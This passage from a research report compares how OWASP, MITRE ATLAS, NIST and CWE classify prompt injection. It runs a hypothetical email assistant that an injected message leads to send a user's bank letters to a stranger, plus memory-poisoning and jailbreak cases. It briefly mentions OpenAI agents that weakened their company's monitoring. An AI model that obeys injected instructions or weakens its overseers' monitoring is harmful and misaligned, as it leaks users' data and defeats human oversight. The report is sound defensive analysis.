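| Hidden context exposure | – | 7, as system prompt leakage | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
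| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

In its 2025 edition, OWASP folded insecure plugin design and model theft, seventh and tenth in 2023, into broader entries. Merging can be sensible, as with unbounded consumption, which covers attackers who overload a service, run up its bills or copy a model by querying it repeatedly. These impacts differ, but they all result from missing limits on use, and quotas help against all of them.

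The 2026 edition kept the same ten subjects and moved eight of them. The main change of scope was to system prompt leakage, now called hidden context exposure. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it now includes tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else the application puts in the prompt without showing the user. OWASP tells developers to assume that users can discover all of it. SC Media adds that developers should keep credentials out of hidden context and not rely on it alone to enforce permissions. MITRE gives much the same advice for the joke-telling agent in CWE-1427.

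### What OWASP means by prompt injection

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* covers both direct and indirect injection. In the direct form, a user's input deliberately or accidentally changes the model's behavior in unintended ways. OWASP also counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the model disregards its safety protocols entirely.

OWASP writes that safeguards in the system prompt and in input handling can reduce prompt injection, whereas preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. Usually only the model's maker can make those updates. A weakness class that combined prompt injection and jailbreaking would therefore recommend a fix to some developers who can't make it.

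In the 2026 edition, OWASP extended the entry to instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and to injections that persist in an assistant's memory. It also advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to design the surrounding system to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go. A developer of the email assistant would learn more from this advice than from the mitigations in CWE-1427.

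OWASP's view of prompt injection has changed since the first edition. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that in 2023 prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid with enough care. He now considers that assumption false. MITRE still places CWE-1427 under command injection, which preserves the older comparison.

### First place with few recorded incidents

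OWASP based its earlier rankings on practitioners' judgment. For 2026 it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for its classifiers to sort. The practitioners' vote still counted for three-quarters of the final ranking, and the incidents for one-quarter.

Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten if ranked on incidents alone. OWASP argues that teams defend against injection so heavily that few clean exploits reach a public database. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record.

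Defensive work may explain part of the gap, but the same argument could justify a high rank for any well-known risk that rarely causes recorded harm. Overlap between entries is another possible explanation. An analyst could file the email assistant's failure under prompt injection, its cause, or sensitive information disclosure, its result. In the GitHub advisories that Shifat and colleagues sorted by OWASP's risks, prompt injection often occurred together with another risk. If OWASP's classifiers chose a single risk for each incident, they could have filed many injections under other entries. Vulnerability databases also omit most flaws on vendors' own servers, where many of the most widely used assistants run.

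The ranking therefore mostly reflects what practitioners worry about, which is useful to know but can't replace a count of mistakes. Improper output handling fell to tenth place even though OWASP widened it to cover terminals and programs that automatically fetch links. Advait Patel, who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent, not because it had become safer. In about two-thirds of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities that Ma and colleagues studied, a product ran code or a database query that the model had generated. A developer who worked only on OWASP's top five would miss the mistake behind those vulnerabilities.

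### A second list for agents

OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 9, 2025, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Agents are products in which a model plans steps and carries them out with tools. According to Respan, OWASP's older list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model has tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions and effects on other systems.

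The email assistant falls on the boundary between the two lists because it is a mail program with a model inside it, and the model can call a sending tool. Many real incidents fall there too, and OWASP advises people to read both lists. That adds an hour of reading for someone planning defenses, but someone who has to choose one label can't use the boundary to decide.

The email assistant's failure fits at least two entries in the agentic list. The stranger's message replaces the user's task with another one, which is agent goal hijack (ASI01). The assistant then uses a legitimate tool to do harm, which is tool misuse (ASI02). The saved-memory case, in which a stranger plants a false note about the user's accountant, also fits memory and context poisoning (ASI06). Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes such poisoning as planting false knowledge that can trigger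 risky behavior in later sessions.

ASI06 is an improvement for that case because the term "memory poisoning" gives an investigator who sees only the later session a reason to ask where the note came from. But OWASP's 2026 entry for prompt injection also covers persistence in memory, so the saved-memory case now fits both lists. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* notes that each agentic entry refers to the related entries in the older list, which helps readers but doesn't remove the overlap.

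The agentic list also includes failures other than data-instruction conflation. Auth0 summarises "rogue agents" (ASI10) as compromised agents that depart from their intended scope and act harmfully or pursue hidden goals. OpenAI's agents that weakened the company's monitoring exceeded their scope, but nobody had compromised them, so even this broad entry fits them only partly.

OWASP's general advice for agents is "least agency", which Aikido explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The maker of the email assistant could let it draft messages freely but leave sending to the user.

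### ATLAS and what the attacker does

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. ATLAS classifies techniques, which are the actions an adversary takes. It groups them by tactic, the purpose they serve at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data from it. Version 5.4.0, from February 2026, has 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques, according to a note on CIRCL.

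MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* technique (AML.T0051) describes an adversary who crafts prompts that make a model act in unintended ways, often by ignoring its original instructions. The adversary may use the injection to gain a first foothold in a system or to issue privileged commands. In the *Direct* sub-technique, the adversary is a user of the model. In the *Indirect* sub-technique, the prompt arrives through a separate data channel, such as text from a website or database, and the target may be an unwitting user. PromptRiskDB, which copies the ATLAS entries, includes a third form in which a user's action or a system event triggers the malicious prompt.

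These divisions make sense for attacks. A direct injection requires access to the product as a user, while an indirect one requires only a way to put text where the model will read it. The triggered form fits the saved-memory case, because the false note does nothing until the user asks about the bank's letters. ATLAS also lists jailbreaks as a separate technique, AML.T0054, although the note on CIRCL describes jailbreaking as using injection to make a model ignore its guardrails. Other ATLAS techniques are specific to agents, including poisoning an agent's context and stealing data through its tool calls.

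But a technique doesn't identify a mistake. Suppose the stranger sends the same message to two assistants, and one of them asks its user before writing to a new address. The user refuses, and no letters leave the account. Both incidents get the same ATLAS label because the stranger used indirect prompt injection each time, but only one product has the vulnerability. ATLAS also has no label for the mistake made by the email client that Zverev and colleagues tested. The client obeyed a harmless request in a message, with no adversary involved, and every ATLAS technique requires an adversary.

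ATLAS also may not lead a defender to a repair. MITRE's separate catalogue of defenses, D3FEND, connects attacks to countermeasures through the digital artifacts they both involve, such as files and network traffic. D3FEND's pages for direct and indirect injection list no artifacts yet, so a defender can't use those connections to find a countermeasure. PromptRiskDB shows one mitigation from ATLAS itself, logging AI telemetry. Logs help a team notice and reconstruct the theft of the bank's letters, but they would not have prevented it.

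### NIST and what the attacker wants

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated its own taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), in 2025. It sorts attacks on generative AI partly by the attacker's goal, which may be to make a system unavailable, corrupt its results, obtain private information or get the model to do something forbidden. It also considers what the attacker can control, such as the queries a model receives or a resource it reads. NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection, as IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* explains.

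In these terms, the stranger who writes to the email assistant wants private information and controls a resource that the model reads. Another stranger might send a message that makes the assistant misreport what the bank wrote. That attacker has a different goal, which is to corrupt the result, but the model makes the same mistake in both cases.

Sorting by the attacker's goal helps distinguish direct attacks. A user who asks for the system prompt wants confidential text, and a user who asks for a dangerous recipe as part of a novel wants forbidden output. NIST's goals separate the two, while OWASP's prompt injection entry covers both. But this distinction depends on the attacker's motive, which a developer may not know. For example, a user might extract the system prompt only to plan a better jailbreak.

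The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) points out that NIST doesn't present its terminology as exhaustive. It criticises ATLAS and OWASP's lists for gaps in how they cover agents, a system's life cycle and harmful content that attacks can produce. New entries could fill many of those gaps without changing what the lists classify.

### The email assistant under each label

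The labels suggest different next steps, depending on who reads them.

| Label | Developer | Tester | Incident responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (OWASP LLM01) | Assume the model will sometimes obey strangers, and limit the consequences | Put instructions in a test email | Find the message that started the theft |
| Excessive agency (OWASP LLM03) | Remove the sending tool, restrict it or require approval | List the actions that run without approval | Work out what else the assistant could have reached |
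| Goal hijack and tool misuse (OWASP ASI01, ASI02) | Compare each tool call with the user's request | Check whether a planted line changes the tool calls | Search the tool records for mail nobody requested |
| Indirect prompt injection (ATLAS) | Identify every source of outside text | Test each of those sources | Look for the same technique in other accounts |
| Indirect injection to obtain private data (NIST) | Identify the data an attacker would want | Try to extract that data | Establish which data left the account |

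Testers get the most from labels based on attacks, since a test is a simulated attack. OWASP's AI Testing Guide has 32 tests, and OWASP separates prompt injection from indirect prompt injection. The separation is practical because a tester can type a direct injection into the product, but has to plant an indirect one in a mailbox or on a web page and wait for the product to read it. The guide also has tests for leaks of sensitive data and for the limits on an agent's behavior. A tester doesn't have to choose just one test and could use all of these on the email assistant.

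Responders also benefit, especially from ATLAS. If the stranger sent the same message to thousands of people, the technique connects the incidents, whichever mail program each victim used. CyberSaint points out that responders look at logs of prompts and responses for the risks in the older OWASP list, but need records of tool calls and of messages between agents for those in the agent list. The email assistant's visible response might be an ordinary summary of the morning's mail, and only the record of the sending tool would show the theft.

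A developer needs to know what the product did wrong, and most of these labels don't identify it. Excessive agency is the exception, because OWASP attributes it to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The email assistant may have all three, since it has a sending tool that it doesn't need for a summary, can write to any address and sends mail without asking. The developer can find and correct each of these mistakes in the design.

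Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to this emphasis. He told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps, and that nobody can approve an agent's behavior in advance because the agent generates it anew on every run. In his view, more gates won't make such a system secure, and developers should concentrate on detecting failures quickly and adapting. The objection has some force against long lists of forbidden behavior, but less against a check on the sending tool. That check examines the address just before a message goes out, so it doesn't need to anticipate how the assistant will behave. Fast detection would also come too late for the user, because a message can't be recalled once a thief has read it.

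### One risk, many weaknesses

OWASP and others have tried to connect these lists to CWE. The 2025 edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications linked to other frameworks under each risk. In 2026, OWASP replaced those links with a single appendix that maps the ten risks to nine frameworks, including CWE and ATLAS. Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, a larger project, had separate files by April 2026 linking both of OWASP's top-ten lists to CWE entries and known CVEs. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released in September 2026, maps 51 entries from four lists to 25 frameworks.

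Such a mapping can't be one to one. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers products that pass a model's output to another component without adequate checks, and its examples correspond to several long-established CWE entries.

| What the product does with the output | CWE entry | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it in a system shell | CWE-78, operating-system command injection | Avoid the shell, or allow only fixed commands |
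| Displays it in a browser | CWE-79, cross-site scripting | Encode it for the page |
| Inserts it into a database query | CWE-89, SQL injection | Use a parameterized query |
| Builds a file path from it | CWE-22, path traversal | Check that the path stays in the permitted folder |

OWASP's single entry is a convenient reminder to distrust the model's output everywhere. The four CWE entries are more useful once a developer knows where the output goes, because the fix depends on the destination.

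However, the familiar repairs don't always transfer. OWASP recommends parameterized queries for every database operation that involves a model's output. That works if the developer has written the query and the model supplies only a value, such as a surname. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chat feature to delete every table in a database, and the model writes the whole query. Parameterization would not help there, since the model controls the query's structure as well as its values. The developer has to restrict what the database will do, as LlamaIndex's developers did. Mapping the risk to CWE-89 is reasonable, but it could lead a developer to the wrong repair.

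*Prompt Injection*, a reference page that matches the attack with entries in several lists, pairs it with CWE-116, CWE-1426 and CWE-1427, among others. These entries describe different mistakes, made at different points between building the prompt and passing on the model's answer. The page also matches prompt injection with OWASP's entry for improper output handling, which a footnote describes as central to most prompt injection threats. These matches help readers find related material, but a list of entry numbers doesn't show which entries are causes and which are later failures.

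MITRE's reference to OWASP has a similar gap. CWE-1427 cites OWASP's entry for prompt injection, as the copy on CVE Find shows, but that entry includes indirect injection and jailbreaks, both of which MITRE warns analysts may need a different CWE. Automatically converting OWASP's label to CWE-1427 would ignore that warning, and converting CWE-1427 to OWASP's label and back could produce three or four CWE entries instead of one.

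These mappings have a different purpose, which they may serve well. According to Guilherme Junior, each file in the crosswalk shows which controls in a framework address a given risk. A bank that already follows one security standard can use this to find the controls relevant to its chatbot. It can tolerate a mapping that is too broad, because an unnecessary control takes some effort but hides nothing. An analyst choosing the root cause of a vulnerability needs a more precise mapping, because every unnecessary label makes the cause less clear.

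Mappings could be more useful to analysts if their makers recorded how the entries in each pair are related. For the email assistant, indirect prompt injection exploits the weakness, disclosure of private data results from it, and excessive agency makes the result worse. CWE already records relationships of this kind between its own entries. Such a mapping would still need an accurate CWE entry, and CWE-1427 is a doubtful match for the email assistant.

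### Using a risk as a label

A CNA could skip the mapping and put an OWASP risk directly in its vulnerability description. For the email assistant, the best choice would be excessive agency, because it identifies a mistake and suggests a fix. Excessive agency is also already an alternate term for CWE-250.

OWASP's Excessive Agency entry is both too narrow and too broad to substitute for a class about data-instruction conflation. It leaves out the chat assistant that reveals its system prompt, because that assistant has no tools and hardly any agency to reduce. It also leaves out a stranger's message that makes the email assistant misreport a letter from the bank. Yet it includes an agent that deletes the wrong files because its model misunderstood an ambiguous request, even though no text from a stranger was involved. OWASP's definition explicitly covers harmful actions that follow from unexpected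 or ambiguous output as well as from manipulated output.

OWASP's numbers would also make poor labels for records that people search years later. LLM06 was sensitive information disclosure in the 2023 edition, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. A CVE record labelled "LLM06" would be ambiguous without the year, and an analyst comparing several years would have to translate every label before counting. The April 2026 version of the crosswalk used the 2025 numbers, so most of its entries are under the wrong risk when read alongside the August list.

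This renumbering makes sense for a ranking, where the number is the rank. CWE numbers don't indicate importance, and an entry keeps its number when MITRE renames it or moves it in the hierarchy. When MITRE shortened the name of CWE-89, the thousands of vulnerabilities already listed under it didn't need new labels. A new weakness class would be just as permanent, which would help everyone who counts vulnerabilities but also gives MITRE a reason to be careful about what it adds.

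## How do new classes enter CWE, and what happened when earlier flaws did not fit?

While building the CVE list from 1999, MITRE sorted vulnerabilities into preliminary types. According to MITRE's *History*, these were sufficient for CVE but too rough to describe what code-scanning products could detect, so MITRE created CWE with finer classes. CWE still grows, partly through suggestions from outside MITRE. Anyone who thinks CWE-1427 misdescribes prompt injection can propose a change or a new entry.

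### From a suggestion to a published entry

A proposal starts with a short web form. MITRE's *Contribute Weakness Content to CWE* lists four required parts for a new weakness: contact information, details of the submission, related weaknesses and references. To change an existing entry, a submitter needs only contact information, the entry's number and details of the change. The proposal then joins the CWE team's queue. After processing it internally, the team adds it to the Content Development Repository on GitHub, where other people can follow it and comment.

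The form is short because MITRE first wants to decide whether the idea is in scope and needs its own entry. If the team approves, the submitter fills in a longer form, MITRE's *CWE Detailed Content Submission Form*. It requires:

- a name, and a summary of the mistake in one or two sentences;
- a longer explanation for developers who may not see the danger;
- the phases of development in which the mistake can enter a product;
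- mitigations, typical consequences and affected platforms;
- at least one demonstrative example.

MITRE also recommends naming a parent entry and several real vulnerabilities. It prefers base-level submissions and advises against putting much work into the examples until the team has accepted the concept. Submissions that ignore the guidelines may take longer or be heavily edited.

The name is the hardest field to fill in for prompt injection. MITRE wants it to state the intended behavior, the mistake, and, where relevant, the affected resource and technology. For example, it would replace "SQL Injection" with "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command". This keeps attack names out of the list, but it also makes submitters commit to a cause in the first line of the form. Someone who knows that email assistants follow instructions from strangers, but isn't sure which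 mistake explains it, will be tempted to borrow a phrase like "improper neutralization" from a neighbouring entry.

The requirements for the mitigation field are less strict. A mitigation may eliminate a weakness or only reduce its frequency or impact, so a class doesn't need a complete fix. Submitters can also rate how effective each mitigation is. MITRE's *Schema Documentation* (2026) defines "High" as frequently eliminating the weakness, and "Defense in Depth" as possibly limiting the harm without preventing the weakness. By those definitions, an approval step in the email assistant is defense in depth, and the "High" rating for sanitizing input in CWE-1427 is even harder to justify.

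AI submissions have then gone to a working group. Its co-chair, Kate Farris, and a member, Alie Fordyce, described the procedure on Cisco's blog. The group takes submissions from the community, discusses which are within scope, and develops those into entries in CWE's format. MITRE updates the list three or four times a year, so a finished entry may wait a few months for a release.

MITRE can revise an entry after publication, but according to the submission form, it is supposed to deprecate the entry and create a new one if a change would alter the underlying meaning. The old number stays in the list as a placeholder, and MITRE doesn't reuse it. A rewritten definition therefore shouldn't change the recorded cause of a vulnerability labelled ten years ago.

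### The 20 months before CWE-1427

The history that MITRE attaches to CWE-1427 shows how this worked for prompt injection:

- **March 27, 2023:** a repository contributor called Manjesh24 submits an entry on prompt injection.
- **August 22, 2023:** a second contributor, JosephTLucas, submits another.
- **June 21, 2024:** Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian makes the submission that MITRE credits as the entry's origin.
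- **September 13, 2024:** MITRE records feedback from the AI working group.
- **November 19, 2024:** MITRE publishes CWE-1427 in version 4.16.

The process took 603 days. Praetorian made its submission after 452 days, and the rest took only five months. The pace most likely picked up because somebody was finally available to do the work. MITRE announced the AI working group on June 10, 2024, eleven days before Praetorian submitted its text. Praetorian's draft may also have been more complete than the earlier two, though MITRE used parts of both.

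MITRE recently added the two contributors from 2023 to the page for CWE-1427. Its copy of the page from January 2026 credits only Praetorian and the working group. A reader of that version would have concluded that CWE dealt with prompt injection in five months, much less than the actual wait.

Little public evidence shows what the working group argued about. The entry's history records only that the group gave feedback on many elements in several meetings. Outsiders couldn't easily follow the drafts either, because in 2024 they had to email MITRE for access to the repository. MITRE made the repository fully public on April 3, 2025, more than four months after publishing CWE-1427.

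In July 2024, MITRE released version 4.15, which introduced CWE-1426, on unvalidated output, and added an AI example to CWE-77, command injection. MITRE also listed AI-related vulnerabilities under older entries such as SQL injection and path traversal. These changes suggest that MITRE first responded largely by showing that existing classes already covered many AI failures. It took the same approach in November, when it placed the new entry beneath CWE-77.

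At least one of the group's leaders described the problem differently. In a post published on September 10, 2024, three days before the date of the group's recorded feedback, Farris and Fordyce traced the difficulty to AI's lack of separate control and data planes. The published definition attributes the problem to the product's prompts instead. This difference could reflect a disagreement in the group, or just CWE's practice of describing mistakes that a product's maker can correct.

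CWE was adding few new classes of any sort, so the long wait doesn't mean that MITRE was reluctant to add AI entries. From version 4.15 to version 4.20, released in April 2026, CWE gained a net six weaknesses, three of which concerned AI. MITRE (2025) announced the third, CWE-1434, on inference settings, in September 2025.

### An early entry for machine learning

In 2013, researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. MITRE added CWE-1039, which covers adversarial input to recognition mechanisms, in March 2018, before most software companies had any reason to think about such attacks.

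For six years, people searching CWE by technology couldn't find its only entry about machine learning. MITRE lets each entry list the technologies it applies to, such as web servers, but didn't add "AI/ML" to the choices until July 2024.

MITRE later extended the entry from altered road signs to chatbots, and made major updates in April 2025. A strict reading of the rule about changes of meaning might have required a new number at some point, because a classifier that misreads a sign makes a different mistake from a chatbot that agrees to a forbidden request. MITRE presumably considered the new text a clarification of a broad class.

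That breadth makes label counts hard to interpret. A vulnerability assigned CWE-1039 in 2019 and another assigned it in 2026 may have different causes. Publishing the class early gave researchers a place to file these flaws, but eight years later nobody had divided it into more specific entries.

### Hardware and the four entries for Spectre

CWE covered only software until February 2020, when MITRE released version 4.0 with a Hardware Design view and its first weaknesses for chips. Engineers at Intel had submitted many of these weaknesses.

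When CWE expanded to cover hardware, MITRE added the new weaknesses to the existing hierarchy instead of building a separate one. CWE-1191, for example, covers a chip whose debugging interface is open to unauthorized users. MITRE placed it under Improper Access Control, alongside software weaknesses that involve the same sort of mistake with a different resource. MITRE now reasons about AI in much the same way when it argues that most AI products contain ordinary weaknesses.

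Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, was harder to fit into CWE. Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting that work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work, known as transient execution, leaves traces in its memory cache. An attacker using Spectre could steer these guesses and then read secrets from the traces by measuring how long later operations took.

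MITRE responded within three months, adding CWE-1037 in March 2018, the same month as CWE-1039. CWE-1037 covers a processor optimization that removes or modifies a protection the developer built into a program. This describes Spectre from the program's side. The programmer had written a check, and the processor briefly bypassed it. But a chip designer can learn very little from the entry about which part of the processor to change.

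More precise descriptions took years. CWE-1342, from October 2021, covers processors that fail to clear the traces of transient execution. In February 2024, version 4.14 added four entries that separate the causes:

| Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| CWE-1420 | Transient execution exposes data, in the general case |
| CWE-1421 | Transient operations reach restricted data in a shared structure, such as a cache |
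| CWE-1422 | The processor forwards incorrect or outdated data to transient operations |
| CWE-1423 | Programs share the state behind the processor's guesses, so one can influence another's transient execution |

These distinctions matter for repair. A designer can deal with CWE-1423 by separating or clearing the shared state when the processor switches between programs, but that wouldn't stop the wrong data from being forwarded in CWE-1422. MITRE asks analysts to use the general entry only if none of the other three fits.

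A working group that included engineers from competitors Intel, AMD and Arm developed the four entries. Scott Constable of Intel Labs reviewed the experience in his talk *An Outsider's Perspective*, given to CWE's hardware group on March 8, 2024.

Spectre resembles prompt injection in several ways. The processor does what its designers intended, and no manufacturer will give up speculative execution, because processors would be much slower without it. Software makers and chip makers can each fix part of the problem. New variants kept appearing after the first patches. MITRE still created weakness classes for Spectre, which undermines the argument that a property of nearly every product can't be a weakness.

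By 2024, processor engineers could name the component behind each kind of leak and explain how to change it. Researchers can't yet do this for the email assistant's model, so finer classes for mechanisms inside the model would probably be premature. Classes for the product around the model don't depend on that research.

### Server-side request forgery

Web developers had a similar problem with requests that a server makes on a user's behalf. Suppose a website lets users supply the address of a profile picture, which the server then downloads. An attacker could instead supply the address of a private machine on the company's network. The server can reach that machine even though the attacker can't reach it directly, and it may return what it finds. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery (SSRF).

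The flaw is much older than its CWE entry. One of MITRE's listed examples dates from 2002, when a web server would connect to other machines at a visitor's request, which let the visitor scan them. MITRE added CWE-918 in February 2013, after conference talks had made the flaw's name popular.

MITRE made server-side request forgery (CWE-918) a child of an existing class that fitted it, the confused deputy (CWE-441). The separate entry was useful because it describes a specific behavior that developers can look for. The server fetches an address that an outsider supplied without checking that the request goes to an expected destination. The usual fix is to restrict the permitted destinations. The general advice for a confused deputy, to preserve the source of the request, wouldn't have led many web developers to that fix.

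SSRF also shows that an entry can be usable even when it is named after an attack. "Server-Side Request Forgery" describes what the attacker does, contrary to MITRE's own naming advice, and MITRE kept the phrase when it shortened the entry's name in version 5.0. Analysts can still apply the entry because its definition states the mistake clearly enough. For CWE-1427, MITRE chose a name that states a mistake, but the entry's scope remains in dispute.

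OWASP gave server-side request forgery (SSRF) its own category in its 2021 list of web application risks, then removed that category from the 2025 list. CWE's entry for SSRF, CWE-918, kept the same number and place throughout.

### Entries that were too broad

One of CWE's oldest disputes is how specific an entry should be. MITRE's *Major Discussion Points for CWE Content* covers whether to split or merge entries and whether an entry describes the underlying weakness. It also notes that several groups of entries specialise a general weakness by resource, as MITRE later did when it specialised command injection for prompts.

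Experience with CWE-20, Improper Input Validation, suggests that narrower classes are more useful. Almost any attack involves input that a product should have handled differently, so analysts could use CWE-20 for nearly anything, especially when a report contained few details. In June 2020 MITRE added six more specific entries, CWE-1284 to CWE-1289, for failures to check properties such as an input's quantity, position, syntax or type. Developers can use these entries to see which check is missing. MITRE also discourages analysts from using CWE-20 as a label and considers it useless for studying trends.

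People have disagreed about what "input validation" means, much as they now disagree about "prompt injection." Some use "input validation" for rejecting bad input, and others for any treatment of input, including escaping. People apply a popular term to flaws whether or not they agree on which mistake it describes. For example, CNAs assigned CWE-1427 to a missing authentication check and to a model-controlled safety switch.

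Advice against broad labels seems to work, though slowly. CWE-20 fell from sixth to twelfth in the 2024 ranking of dangerous weaknesses. MITRE suggests in *2025 key insights* (2025) that its warnings may have led CNAs to choose more precise entries. The same analysis shows how much a broad label can conceal. Analysts applied CWE-269, Improper Privilege Management, directly to 219 vulnerabilities, but MITRE's earlier counting method would have put 633 under it.

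MITRE sometimes deprecates an entry. Its list of changes for version 5.0 shows three newly deprecated weaknesses: insecure temporary files (CWE-377), unchecked error conditions (CWE-391) and insufficient session expiration (CWE-613). Of the three, CWE-391 most clearly shows the risk of combining different mistakes in a new class. It drew on three earlier taxonomies, which separately described a program noticing an error and doing nothing about it, never checking for the error, and letting an error pass unhandled to another part of the program. Analysts used the entry for all three mistakes, and a note on its page had marked it for deprecation for years before MITRE deprecated it.

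A single class for every attack that people call prompt injection could end up in the same position. It would hold the email assistant, the jailbreak and the secret a developer left in a prompt. Analysts would have to sort them again later, because existing CVE records keep a deprecated class's number until somebody edits them.

### What CWE 5.0 changed

Version 5.0 mainly changed the format in which MITRE stores entries to one called Schema 8.0. The release made major changes to 1,179 entries and added 16 weaknesses, none of which are in the AI-specific grouping.

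The most useful addition for disputed classes is probably the Dimensions field. MITRE (2026) published sample data before the release that shows how it works. A test version of Improper Access Control has two dimensions:

`Behavior-Type: Access Control`

`Behavior-Property: Improper`

The first records what the product is supposed to do, and the second records how it goes wrong. Another test entry has dimensions attached to its parent link, showing that the entry and its parent differ in the property of the behavior and the type of resource. Until now, readers had to infer such differences from the names. A reviewer can now ask a submitter to state exactly how a proposed class differs from its parent, and reject the proposal if the answer is only a new name for the attack.

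Few entries have this information yet. CWE-20 has it, but CWE-1427 doesn't.

Another new field, Technical_Nuance, holds short explanations of fine distinctions. CWE-20 has one, as do several variants of path traversal, in which an attacker uses a file path to escape from a permitted folder. Maintainers could use the field to explain a difficult boundary to analysts while keeping the definition short. They could also end up using it for disagreements that the definition should settle, as they now do with CWE-1427's mapping comment.

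The new "Overlaps" relationship between entries is symmetric. It describes two overlapping entries more accurately than forcing one to be the other's parent, but an analyst still needs guidance on which label to choose for a flaw that fits both.

MITRE also added phases of development for AI and for hardware. The older submission form offers 16 phases, from policy to manufacturing, but none for model training. When MITRE wrote in CWE-1427 that careless training could introduce the weakness, it had to file the remark under "Implementation", which normally means writing code. The current page adds the label "AI: Training" and uses "AI: Prompting" for detection. These labels help separate what the model's maker can do from what the email company can do.

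Two smaller changes would have helped record the history of CWE-1427. An entry can now have more than one submission, each with several names, so MITRE can properly record independent proposals of the same idea. Notes can also carry a version and a date. MITRE expects this to help especially with maintenance notes and research gaps, where readers have had trouble telling whether a remark about a fast-moving technology was still current.

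Schema 8.0 breaks some programs that read CWE data, so MITRE released version 4.21 alongside it, with parallel content in the old format. Version 4.21 includes some of the new concepts only as supplementary notes or in reduced form, so a CNA whose software still uses the 4.x releases may have no structured way to search or compare dimensions.

### A group for every domain

In September 2026 MITRE also invited people to join a Cross-Domain Special Interest Group, meant to unify earlier field-specific efforts. The group covers how MITRE defines, presents and maps weaknesses across software, hardware, AI and other domains. Core members will meet for an hour each month, and quarterly workshops will be open to the wider community.

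A group that works on both software and AI entries is well placed to notice when an AI entry repeats an older software entry, or when one page makes the advice on another obsolete. Such a group might have caught the outdated mapping advice in CWE-1426 sooner.

But an hour a month isn't much time to develop a difficult class. CWE-1461, Hardware Simulation/Synthesis Mismatch, in version 5.0, is an example of the more intensive method. Engineers simulate a chip's design before software converts it into circuits, and the finished circuits may behave differently from the simulation in a way that affects security. MITRE credits a temporary working group of 26 people from chip companies, universities and government with refining the entry's scope, examples and relationship to existing classes. The group used AI to draft some of the material, which experts then reviewed and edited. Three members,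 Arun Kanuparthi, Hareesh Khattri and Parbati Manna of Intel, had also helped write some of the first hardware entries for version 4.0.

The cross-domain group could set up a similar team for prompt injection, with people who build assistants as well as people who train models.

### What preceded the lasting classes, and what delay cost

Compared with earlier flaws, prompt injection didn't wait unusually long for an entry.

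| Flaw | Early public sign | CWE entry | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side request forgery | A vulnerability from 2002 | CWE-918, February 2013 | Ten years |
| Adversarial input | Research on image classifiers, 2013 | CWE-1039, March 2018 | Four years |
| Spectre, first entry | Disclosure in January 2018 | CWE-1037, March 2018 | Under three months |
| Spectre, detailed entries | Disclosure in January 2018 | CWE-1420 to CWE-1423, February 2024 | Six years |
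| Prompt injection | Simon Willison names it, September 2022 | CWE-1427, November 2024 | Two years and two months |

The entries that MITRE waited to write have held up best. By the time it wrote CWE-918, many unrelated websites had the same flaw, and people could describe it without mentioning the attacker. The detailed Spectre entries followed years of new variants, which showed engineers where the causes differed. In both cases, people also knew what a careful designer would do differently. MITRE wrote CWE-1037 and CWE-1039 after a shorter wait, and they describe their subjects more loosely.

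Four flaws are too few to establish a rule, and waiting does not in itself improve a definition. The definition of CWE-391 remained unsettled after years. The first Spectre entry may have helped the later ones by giving specialists something to criticise. Rejected proposals would also be useful evidence, since some may have had plenty of examples and a clear cause. Researchers can start to study them now that the repository is public.

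The lack of a CWE entry did little to delay the first repairs. Operating system makers began issuing patches for Spectre in January 2018, before CWE had an entry for it. Similarly, a company that learns its email assistant is leaking bank letters can add an approval step without a CWE number.

Without a specific class, analysts filed many Spectre-type flaws under general entries for leaked information, which made it hard to count the different causes. Something similar happened with prompt injection. In April 2024, seven months before CWE-1427 existed, Microsoft announced that it would publish CWE labels for its vulnerabilities. Even after the entry appeared, Microsoft's record for EchoLeak and most of the GitHub advisories that Shifat and colleagues sampled used older labels. Nobody systematically relabels old records, so each month without a good class adds records that later studies will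 misread.

Publishing quickly also has drawbacks. The AI working group chose to do so with CWE-1426, and more than two years later, a CNA that follows MITRE's mapping advice still can't use the entry to record that a product trusted a model's output.

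## What changes have been proposed, and would they improve matters?

To improve its treatment of prompt injection, MITRE could keep CWE-1427 under command injection and correct its notes, give the entry a different parent or several parents, create a class for products that fail to separate instructions from data, or leave the hierarchy unchanged and use the new fields in version 5.0 to record how the existing entries relate. Most published proposals are for new classes, and they show that it is hard to write a class that describes a mistake.

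### Proposals from outside MITRE

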